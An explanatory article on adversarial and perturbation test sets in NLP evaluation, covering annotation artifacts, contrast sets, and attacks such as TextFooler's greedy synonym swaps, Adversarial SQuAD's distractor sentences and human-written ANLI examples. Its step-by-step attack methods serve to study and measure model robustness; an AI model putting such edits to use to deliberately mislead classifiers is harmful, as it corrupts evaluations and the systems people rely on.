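# Adversarial splits and perturbation test sets in language-model evaluation: what they diagnose and how models overfit to them

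## What is an adversarial test set, and why build one?

An adversarial test set is a collection of examples that researchers choose or edit so that a language model is likely to get them wrong. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use these sets alongside ordinary benchmarks, which draw their test examples from the same source as the training data and yield an average score. An adversarial set checks whether a model that does well on a task has a particular ability the task was supposed to require, such as handling negation or keeping track of who did what to whom. Many of these sets target a specific weakness without being designed to defeat a model, so researchers also use the broader terms "diagnostic set" and "challenge set".

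Potts's Stanford lecture slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, compare standard and adversarial evaluation. In a standard evaluation, researchers create a dataset from a single process, divide it into separate training and test parts, develop a system on the training part, and measure its accuracy on the test part only after development is over. In an adversarial evaluation, they develop the system however they like, then assemble new test examples that they suspect or know will be hard for it. In Potts's description, researchers end both procedures by reporting the result as an estimate of the system's capacity to generalize. An adversarial result needs careful interpretation because it depends on how hard the builders made the examples. A score of 40% on an adversarial set does not mean that the model would fail on 60% of what its users type.

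### The ordinary test

Much of the work on diagnostic sets concerns two tasks. The first is extractive reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by marking a stretch of a given passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write 107,785 such questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage states that precipitation falls under gravity, and the question is what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here and not a location. Rajpurkar and colleagues split the articles at random into training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%) sets. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

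Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. To build the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. The corpus contains 570,152 labelled pairs. A later corpus, MultiNLI, extends the task to many genres of text.

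The gold label, the answer that counts as correct in scoring, comes from a vote. For every SNLI test example, four workers labelled the sentence pair in addition to its author, and Bowman and colleagues used whichever label at least three of the five had chosen. About 2% of the pairs they checked had no such majority, and they left these out of their experiments. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, follows the same rule. The vote applies only to the original wording, so anyone who edits an example has to establish its label again.

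Since about 2018, researchers have usually built a model for such a task by fine-tuning an existing one. They start with a model such as BERT, which has already been trained on large amounts of general text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task.

A test is in-distribution when its examples come from the same source as the training examples and are collected by the same procedure. Statisticians call the underlying assumption "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, point out that under this assumption a system gains little from handling phenomena that are rare in the data. For example, a system that ignores negation is penalized little in training or in the test, because few sentences contain it.

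### How a high score can come without the skill

The second problem, after rare phenomena, is artifacts, which are surface cues that occur in both the training and test data but have nothing to do with the task. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) notes that in both the training and test sets of SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples but are common in contradictions. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears will usually be right, even if it never compares the two sentences.

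The explanation lies in how people wrote the sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, observe that "sleeping" contradicts any activity, so a hurried worker can use it to contradict almost any caption. They attribute "cat" to the many dog photographs in the source material. To measure how much such habits reveal about the labels, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Judging an inference requires the premise too, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. No single word explains these results, because even the most informative words are fairly infrequent. Hypothesis length also helps, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and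 entailed ones short.

A model given both sentences may not use the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier can exploit. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. This gap suggests that the model uses the cues, but the Hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) provides more direct evidence. It studies a model trained on full SNLI pairs and estimates how much each word matters to a prediction by leaving the word out. In one contradiction, "sleeping" received extremely high importance, while other words that the correct inference depends on received little. The result depends somewhat on the measure used. A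 more conventional measure, based on the model's confidence, often ranked the known artifacts only fifth or sixth.

The individual examples can still be labelled correctly. In one SNLI pair, for instance, a man who is sleeping cannot also be inspecting a uniform. The problem is how often certain words appear with each label, and deleting the offending examples may not fix it. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels.

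Language models, like hurried crowd workers, can leave clues to the label in the sentences they write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to three language models from 2023, then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. It reached 96% accuracy on the hypotheses written by GPT-4, 91% on Llama-2's and 86% on Mistral 7B's, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Newer models may produce different patterns, but machine-written data can't be presumed cleaner.

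Even so, interest in the problem seems to have faded. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and found none about artifacts among the 80 from the last three years. The submission checklists of two main venues, ACL and NeurIPS, also have no questions about artifacts or the choice between random and adversarial test data. The review covers only a sample of the literature, and Proebsting and Poliak's paper dates from 2024, so research on artifacts seems to have declined rather than stopped.

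### What the builders change, and whether a model guides them

Builders of diagnostic sets can change the examples themselves, the selection of examples, or the split between training and test data. They can make any of these changes with or without reference to a model's errors.

Some test sets are made by editing existing examples. Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to test items, usually ones that change the correct answer, without a model in the loop. The resulting groups of items are called contrast sets. In one from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, a true sentence about two chow dogs becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". Build It Break It, a shared task that Ettinger and colleagues organized in 2017, did use model errors. Teams of "breakers" saw the competing systems' predictions on some development data, then altered sentences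 from a fixed pool, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", guessing that a simple sentiment system would treat "mad" as negative. That edit is label-preserving, since both sentences are positive, while the change from two dogs to three is label-changing. Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang made in 2017 by adding a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages, also preserves the correct answer.

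Selection builds a test set by keeping some of a dataset's examples, unchanged. Rajpurkar and colleagues offer a way to do this for SQuAD without using any question-answering model's errors. They find a word that the question shares with the sentence containing the answer, then trace the grammatical path from that word to the question word ("who", "what") in the question and to the answer in the answer sentence. They count the insertions and deletions needed to turn one path into the other, and take the lowest count over all shared words. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" have a distance of zero; other pairs reach six or more. Keeping only the pairs with large distances would give a diagnostic subset of SQuAD. The Hard part of SNLI was also selected from existing examples, but on the basis of a classifier's mistakes.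 Adversarial filtering builds whole datasets in a similar way, by removing from a pool the examples that are easy for a chosen model. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, lists SWAG, a set of questions about how a described scene continues, among the datasets built with such adversarial methods.

The third option is to redraw the split. Dhar and colleagues mention partitions by date and by query as alternatives to random division. In GeoQuery, a collection of English questions paired with database queries, a query-based split puts all questions that share a query pattern on the same side, so a model cannot succeed by reusing a pattern it has memorized. An adversarial split makes the training and test parts as different as possible. One could also split by a model's errors, for example by training on the Easy examples of SNLI and testing on the Hard ones. Any new split changes the training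 data, so researchers must retrain the model before testing it.

When a model's errors guide the construction of a test set, that model is the adversary model and the set is model-coupled. Gardner and colleagues deliberately avoided this. They thought it acceptable to try a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena deserved effort, but held that watching its outputs while editing would bias the set towards that model's quirks.

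### Diagnostic sets and probing classifiers

The word "probing" has two meanings in NLP. Gardner and colleagues write of probing a model's decision boundary, by which they mean feeding it edited inputs and looking at its answers. Elsewhere, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. For example, they might train a classifier to tell from a model's representation of a sentence whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the model may not use it in its answers. A diagnostic set instead gives evidence about the answers themselves. The similar names add to the confusion, since the literature that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) surveys also calls probes "diagnostic classifiers".

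### Where the idea comes from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, of which a theory predicts that speakers will accept only one. The computational version closest to today's diagnostic sets began with sentences that Terry Winograd discussed in 1972. Potts gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", where "it" refers to the suitcase. Changing only "small" to "large" makes "it" refer to the trophy. In 2013 Hector Levesque argued for testing machines with questions of this sort, which "cheap tricks" should not be able to answer, and admitted that there was no easy way to find them. One example is "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?", which a person can answer by working out that its legs are too short for the hedges. A question's form alone does not make it adversarial in this sense. Potts regards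 the Winograd section of GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, as a standard evaluation whose items merely resemble Winograd's.

Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, turned the idea into a general scheme. He was dissatisfied with scoring models by their agreement with human annotation. Such a score shows only that a model has reproduced what certain annotators, with certain training, would have written about certain data, and long reuse of one test set might lead a whole research community to overfit to it. He proposed three roles, each of which a person or a program can fill. "John" (after the corpus linguist John Sinclair) selects real sentences. "Zellig" (after the linguist Zellig Harris) takes each real sentence $x_n$ and makes a corrupted version $y_n$. "Claude" (after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory) receives the two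 in random order and makes a choice $z_n$ as to which is the fake. Over $N$ rounds the score is the share of correct choices:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{z_n = y_n\}$$

Guessing gives an $S$ of 0.5. Claude wants a high $S$, and Zellig wants a low one. John does well if his data make Zellig's job harder, which also means a high $S$. Zellig may be a linguist whose corruptions are based on a theory, as in a minimal pair, or a language model that searches the strings close to $x_n$ for the most probable one.

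Most later diagnostic sets drop the real-or-fake question and ask the model to do its ordinary task on the altered input, but Smith's account of what makes a good Zellig still applies. No Claude can do better than chance if Zellig only swaps common words for others of the same grammatical class, while every Claude wins if Zellig strings letters together with no knowledge of the language. A useful Zellig defeats the systems of its day, but not all of them equally, so its quality can only be judged relative to those systems. Smith proposed testing each performer against a wide range of opponents, which makes a result less likely to reflect one opponent's idiosyncrasies. He also reported an objection from a colleague, Dan Bikel, that this competition might not lead to better models of language, and granted that researchers could focus on $S$ and lose sight of the phenomena it was meant to expose.

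## How are edits found that make a particular model fail?

Researchers find examples that defeat a particular model in two main ways. They can run a program that tries many edits and checks the model's answer after each one, or they can ask people to write new examples while watching the model's answers. Both methods produce model-coupled sets. With either method, an edit may change the correct answer without anyone noticing, so an answer counted as an error may actually be correct.

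### The four parts of an automatic search

In this literature, an "attack" is any procedure that searches for an edit that makes a model fail. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks into four parts, sorts 16 published attacks by these parts, and rebuilds them in one software library.

The goal function determines whether an edit has succeeded. For a classifier, the usual goal is any wrong label, while for a translation system it might be a translation that shares no words with the original translation. The transformation generates candidate edits, for example by replacing a word with a thesaurus synonym, swapping neighbouring letters, or inserting a character that looks like another. Constraints reject candidates that change the text too much, for example by altering a word's part of speech or the meaning of the sentence. The search method determines which candidates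 to try and in what order.

Written out, the attack starts from an input $x$ that a model $F$ answers correctly and looks for an edited input $x'$ such that

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $G$ is the goal function and $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the constraints. The model under attack appears in $G$ but not in the constraints, which compare only the two texts. They are a substitute for a person's judgement that the edit is fair.

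The search method matters because there are too many candidates to try. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible replacements, the sentence has more than $10^{20}$ versions. A greedy search changes one word at a time, choosing the best option each time and never going back. A beam search keeps several partly edited versions at once, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of them. Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some, such as HotFlip, use the model's gradients (the internal quantities that training relies on), while "black-box" attacks only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

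### A greedy attack on one sentence

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler, a greedy black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. It needs the model's predicted label and the probability the model gives to each label.

Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "A charming film with a clever plot" and gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 0.94. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $Y$ falls:

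$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

$X$ is the sentence, $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the sentence without that word, and $F_Y$ is the probability of $Y$. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. In the example, the probability falls to 0.61 without "charming", 0.72 without "clever", 0.90 without "plot" and 0.92 without "film", so the importance scores are 0.33, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.02. The program ignores function words such as "a" and "with".

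It then tries to replace the most important word. It looks for synonyms by collecting up to 50 of the nearest words in a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. It drops words that have a different part of speech or that change the embedding of the whole sentence too much, then runs the model on the sentence with each remaining word substituted.

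| Word to replace | Sentence sent to the model | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | A delightful film with a clever plot | 0.95 | dropped |
| "charming" | A lovely film with a clever plot | 0.91 | dropped |
| "charming" | A cute film with a clever plot | 0.70 | kept, as the lowest probability |
| "clever" | A cute film with a skilful plot | 0.73 | dropped |
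| "clever" | A cute film with a smart plot | 0.66 | dropped |
| "clever" | A cute film with a crafty plot | 0.41 | label flips; similarity to the original 0.90 |
| "clever" | A cute film with a cunning plot | 0.46 | label flips; similarity 0.93, so kept |

No replacement for "charming" changes the label, so the program keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the original label and moves on to "clever". Two replacements for "clever" bring that probability below 0.5. The program picks the one whose sentence is closer to the original, even though the other lowers the probability further, and stops. It has used 15 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and seven for the replacements. The attack would have failed if the program had run out of words before the label changed.

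It's debatable whether "A cute film with a cunning plot" is still as clearly positive as the original. The program can't determine this because it has only similarity scores.

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each of several datasets. On short movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and an average of 166 queries per review. On SNLI, it fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. They repeated the attack without the importance ranking, so that the program changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on the movie reviews and 59.2% on SNLI. Replacing randomly chosen words therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but most of the drop comes from choosing words by their effect on this particular model.

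### Adversarial SQuAD

Synonym attacks test whether a model is oversensitive, meaning that it changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for the opposite fault, which they called overstability. An overstable model treats a sentence as answering the question merely because the two share many words. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of the SQuAD passage and left the question unchanged.

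Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps:

1. It changes the question so that it asks about something else. Nouns and adjectives become antonyms, and names and numbers become similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" turns into a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list with 26 types. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
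3. It joins the two into a statement with about 50 hand-written grammar rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each repair the grammar, and three more remove versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent then runs the model being tested with each one and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent instead adds one approved sentence at random, so it never queries a model.

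AddAny doesn't require the added text to be grammatical, and it uses the model's output to choose each word. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other common words plus every word of the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1 score, calculated from the model's probabilities over possible answers. It stops when the model's top answer has an F1 of zero. The result is gibberish that contains many of the question's words. AddCommon works the same way but tries only common words.

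Jia and Liang developed these methods on single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, two neural networks from 2016. (An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies.) The researchers used 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the SQuAD development set, on which the four systems averaged an F1 of 75.7 before they added any sentences.

| Method | Queries the model? | Grammatical? | Average F1 of the four systems |
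|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | no | yes | about 43 |
| AddSent | yes, a few times, for its answers | yes | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | yes, many times, for its probabilities | no | 46.1 |
| AddAny | yes, many times, for its probabilities | no | 6.7 |

They also ran AddSent on twelve published systems that they hadn't used during development. Across all sixteen systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and none scored above 47. They didn't run AddAny on the twelve because some didn't output probabilities.

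The sixteen systems average about 47 on AddOneSent, so roughly three quarters of the drop under AddSent occurs without any choice based on the system's answers. Whether "Adversarial SQuAD" is model-coupled therefore depends on the variant. For instance, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) analyses released examples that are model-independent.

Jia and Liang checked whether the added sentences also misled people, using the majority answer from three crowd workers for each question. Human F1 fell from 92.6 on the original passages to 79.5 on AddSent. AddSent exaggerates the drop because it keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and people who answer the same question five times will sometimes slip for unrelated reasons. On AddOneSent, which has only one version of each question, human F1 was 89.2. When a system failed on AddSent, it took its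 answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. In a manual check of 100 failures by the BiDAF ensemble, Jia and Liang found only one added sentence that could count as answering the question. In that sentence, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning.

### People who write against a model

A person can also search for inputs that make the model fail. The writer can use any sentence and draws on experience of what has fooled the model so far. Other people then check that the answer marked as correct is right, whereas automatic attacks rely on constraints on their edits to keep it right.

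In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method to build the inference dataset ANLI. A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The adversary model then classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, the worker explained why the label was correct and what might have confused the model.

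At least two other people then labelled each example that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, Nie and colleagues kept the example. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie, and examples on which the writer and the checkers still differed were discarded. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, as opposed to ranged weapons. The writer, asked for a contradiction, wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model answered "entailment". The first checker chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction.

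They collected data in three rounds, each against a stronger adversary:

- In round 1 it was BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI.
- In round 2 it was RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, which they had also trained on a fact-checking dataset and on the examples from round 1. They trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.
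- In round 3 they again used a group of RoBERTa models, now with the round 2 data added to their training. The passages, which had all come from Wikipedia, now also came from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

The development and test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and that passed the check. The training set also includes examples the model got right. Some test examples come from workers who wrote none of the training data, so a model can't do well on them just by learning those workers' habits.

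The checks removed many of the apparent failures. In round 1 the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%. The figures were 16.6% and 8.1% in round 2, and 17.5% and 8.6% in round 3, so in those rounds the checkers did not confirm about half of the apparent failures. Without the checks, the model would have been marked wrong on a good part of the test set for disagreeing with a doubtful label. An expert who reviewed 500 development examples from each round still found 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

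*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced three reading-comprehension datasets, now known together as AdversarialQA, written to make BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large fail, with one dataset for each model. All three models had been trained on SQuAD. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then answered the same question. The model's answer was counted as correct if its word overlap with the worker's answer gave an F1 above 40%, so "New York City" would be accepted when the worker had marked "New York". The worker kept writing questions until the model failed. Workers succeeded against BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. Each dataset has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions.

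Bartolo and colleagues screened the workers, then reviewed samples of their output and discarded all work from anyone whose success rate fell below 80%. To check the answers in the development and test sets, they gave each question to three more people and kept it if at least one of them gave the same answer as the writer. By this standard, 88.0% of the questions written against BiDAF were answerable, 85.4% of those against BERT and 82.6% of those against RoBERTa.

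This rule is looser than the one for ANLI, where at least two checkers had to support an example. Bartolo and colleagues were lenient because stronger adversaries push people to write harder questions, and a strict rule would remove questions that are hard but fair. As a result, a question may stay in the test set even though two out of three checkers gave a different answer. The F1 of a randomly chosen checker on the final test sets was 78.5 for the BiDAF questions, 76.9 for BERT's and 73.7 for RoBERTa's, so a model's score on these sets shouldn't be compared with a perfect 100.

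### Does the correct answer survive the edit?

Automatic attacks usually give the edited text the label of the original. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin and colleagues tested this for TextFooler by asking people to classify the original and edited versions of 100 movie reviews and 100 SNLI pairs. The two labels agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Some edits clearly failed, such as one that replaced "biking" with "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking". Entailment labels are especially fragile, because changing "kid" to "girl" in a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a neutral pair.

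*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) reports similar figures for an attack that introduces grammatical mistakes. Two of its authors labelled 200 sentences before and after the attack, and their labels stayed the same for 87.5% of the examples from MultiNLI and 88% of those from SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences. The edits did not cause every change of label, since the original annotators of MultiNLI agreed with each other only about 92% of the time.

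*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a less favourable picture of TextFooler and an earlier synonym attack, GeneticAttack. Ten crowd workers saw each original text beside its edited version and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set for a valid edit. They argue that earlier surveys gave better results partly because those surveys asked whether the texts were "similar", and people tend to call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words. A grammar checker also found more errors after the edit than before it in 50% of TextFooler's examples.

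Some of the edits reverse the meaning. In one film review, changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" moved the model's prediction from negative to positive. This counted as a successful attack, but the new prediction was arguably correct for the edited text.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the constraints until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each replacement word and the original word, and at least 0.98 between the edited and original sentences. They also rejected edits in which the grammar checker found new errors. They kept TextFooler's search method and attacked BERT models fine-tuned on five datasets.

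| Dataset | Task | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | sentiment of long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | sentiment of business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | sentiment of short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | inference | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | inference | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in success rates came from the rule about individual words. Removing that rule alone brought the rates back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference. The attacks had mostly succeeded by using replacement words that weren't close synonyms.

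A similarity threshold strict enough to remove most of the bad edits will also remove some good ones, so some of the failures that disappeared were probably valid. An edit can also lose a shade of meaning without changing the label, as when a positive review's "riveting" becomes "exciting". This helps explain why 92% of TextFooler's edited reviews kept their label in one study while its edits scored only 3.28 for meaning in another. The true rate of fair successes probably lies between the two columns of the table, but neither study establishes it.

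Differences in constraints can also distort comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because its constraints were looser. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with identical constraints on the MR reviews, and the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search. The rates were 95.0% and 91.1% with TextFooler's loose constraints, and 12.0% and 10.6% with the strict ones. The greedy search did need far fewer queries.

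Later work supports having people check the edits. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes also reporting a "real" success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if people judge that the meaning has survived. If an attack fooled a model on 80 out of 100 texts but people accepted only 30 of those edits, its real success rate would be 30%. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that a significant portion of the examples from leading attacks would fail a human quality check. It also found that people's judgements of grammar didn't match those of grammar-checking tools, so readers might still see new errors in the edits from Morris and colleagues, even though such a tool found none.

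Researchers now run the same attacks on large language models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) applied TextAttack to 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They attacked Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack could change the question and the instructions but not the four options. They guided the search using the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D, which makes a general-purpose model behave like a four-way classifier. Their main aim was to lower one model's accuracy without affecting others, but they also found that swapping or deleting characters generally lowered accuracy less than replacing whole words.

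Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that modern models cope well with typing errors, whereas replacing a word can subtly change the meaning. If it does, the option marked as correct may no longer be right. "Speed" and "velocity" are near-synonyms in everyday English, but swapping them in a physics question could change its answer. The attacks used automatic constraints on meaning and grammatical role, but the results on TextFooler give reason to doubt that such constraints are enough. For exam questions, the best check would be to have someone who knows the subject answer the edited version without seeing the original key.

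### What one failure establishes

Once people have confirmed the correct answer, a successful edit shows that the model is wrong on that input. If the model answered the original correctly and gives the same answers on every run, the edit also shows that the changed words caused the error. One confirmed error is enough to refute a claim that the model always handles such cases.

It says little about how often the model makes this kind of error. An attack's success rate is the share of original texts for which the search found at least one edit that worked, and a search may try hundreds. Suppose that each fair edit of a sentence had a 2% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 edits would succeed is then

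$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The attack would have a success rate of 64% against a model that answers 98% of the edited sentences correctly. Real edits aren't independent, and a greedy search does better than random guessing, so the formula can't convert one rate into the other, but it shows how much the two can differ. To estimate how common an error is, researchers would need to sample edits without looking at the model's answers, or collect inputs from actual use.

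The cause of the error is also unknown. Liu and colleagues distinguish a weakness in the original dataset, which may lack examples of a certain kind, from a weakness in the model, which may be unable to learn the skill even with such examples. Morris and colleagues illustrate *TextAttack* with a review that praises a "perfect performance by the actor". When TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless", a BERT classifier went from 99% confidence in "positive" to 100% confidence in "negative". This single pair of sentences is consistent with several explanations. "Spotless" could have been rare in the training reviews or have appeared mostly in negative ones, or the model might have trouble with praise that borrows a word from another setting.

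Patterns across many failures can narrow down the possible explanations. Jia and Liang found that 41.5% of the questions on which the BiDAF ensemble withstood AddSent shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those on which it failed. This fits their view that the system looked for matching words, but the two groups of questions also differed in length, so the comparison can't show that word matching alone decided the outcome.

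## What do small edits made without a model show?

Experts can also edit test examples by hand without consulting a model. They don't know which edits will cause errors, so the score doesn't depend on how long anyone searched for failures. Gardner and colleagues built their contrast sets this way, and later researchers made similar edits to mathematics problems.

### The area around one test example

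A decision boundary is usually a line or surface that separates inputs with different labels. It is hard to picture such a line between sentences, so Gardner and colleagues define the boundary as the set of all possible inputs together with their correct labels. The local decision boundary around a test example $x$ is the part of that set close to $x$:

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

Here $x'$ is a nearby input, $y'$ is its correct label, $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $\epsilon$ sets how far "nearby" extends. A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample of these nearby inputs, usually ones whose label $y'$ differs from the label of $x$. Gardner and colleagues rely on experts, rather than a formula for $d$, to judge whether an edited text is similar to the original but different in meaning.

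Small edits are useful because they change the answer while leaving most artifacts in place. One example comes from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. When a DROP question asks about the order of two events, the events usually appear in the passage in chronological order, so a model can do well by assuming that the event mentioned first happened first. The experts swapped the dates of the two events and left the rest of the passage unchanged, which makes this shortcut give the wrong answer.

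Keeping models out of the editing prevents the set from being tailored to one model's quirks. However, Gardner and colleagues concede that existing models may still bias a contrast set that experts make after a dataset's release, presumably because the experts already know where those models tend to fail. They recommend publishing contrast sets together with new datasets, although their own ten sets were all for datasets already in use.

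### Results on ten datasets

NLP researchers, usually the people who had built the original dataset, wrote up to about 1,000 edited examples for each of the ten datasets. A typical edit took one to three minutes. For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues then took one of the best models available in 2020, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on both the original and edited examples.

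They also measured contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Edited examples (sets) | Original score | Edited score | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | reasoning over numbers in a passage | 947 (623) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | judging sentences about two photographs | 994 (479) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
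| Quoref | working out whom a passage refers to | 700 (415) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 488 (488) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 217 (217) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| English parsing | what a prepositional phrase modifies | 150 (150) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and accuracy for the others.

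The edited examples might be harder than the originals. To check this, team members answered at least 100 original questions and one edited version of each for four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Human scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES (which asks readers to apply a scientific passage to a new situation) and 6.8 on Quoref. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, so extra difficulty could account for a good part of that drop. It explains very little of the model's drop on IMDb.

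They didn't run this check on DROP, where performance fell the most. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model did best on those that added a reasoning step, with an F1 of 67.5, compared with 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. An extra step should make a question harder, so this suggests that added difficulty was not the main cause of the fall.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

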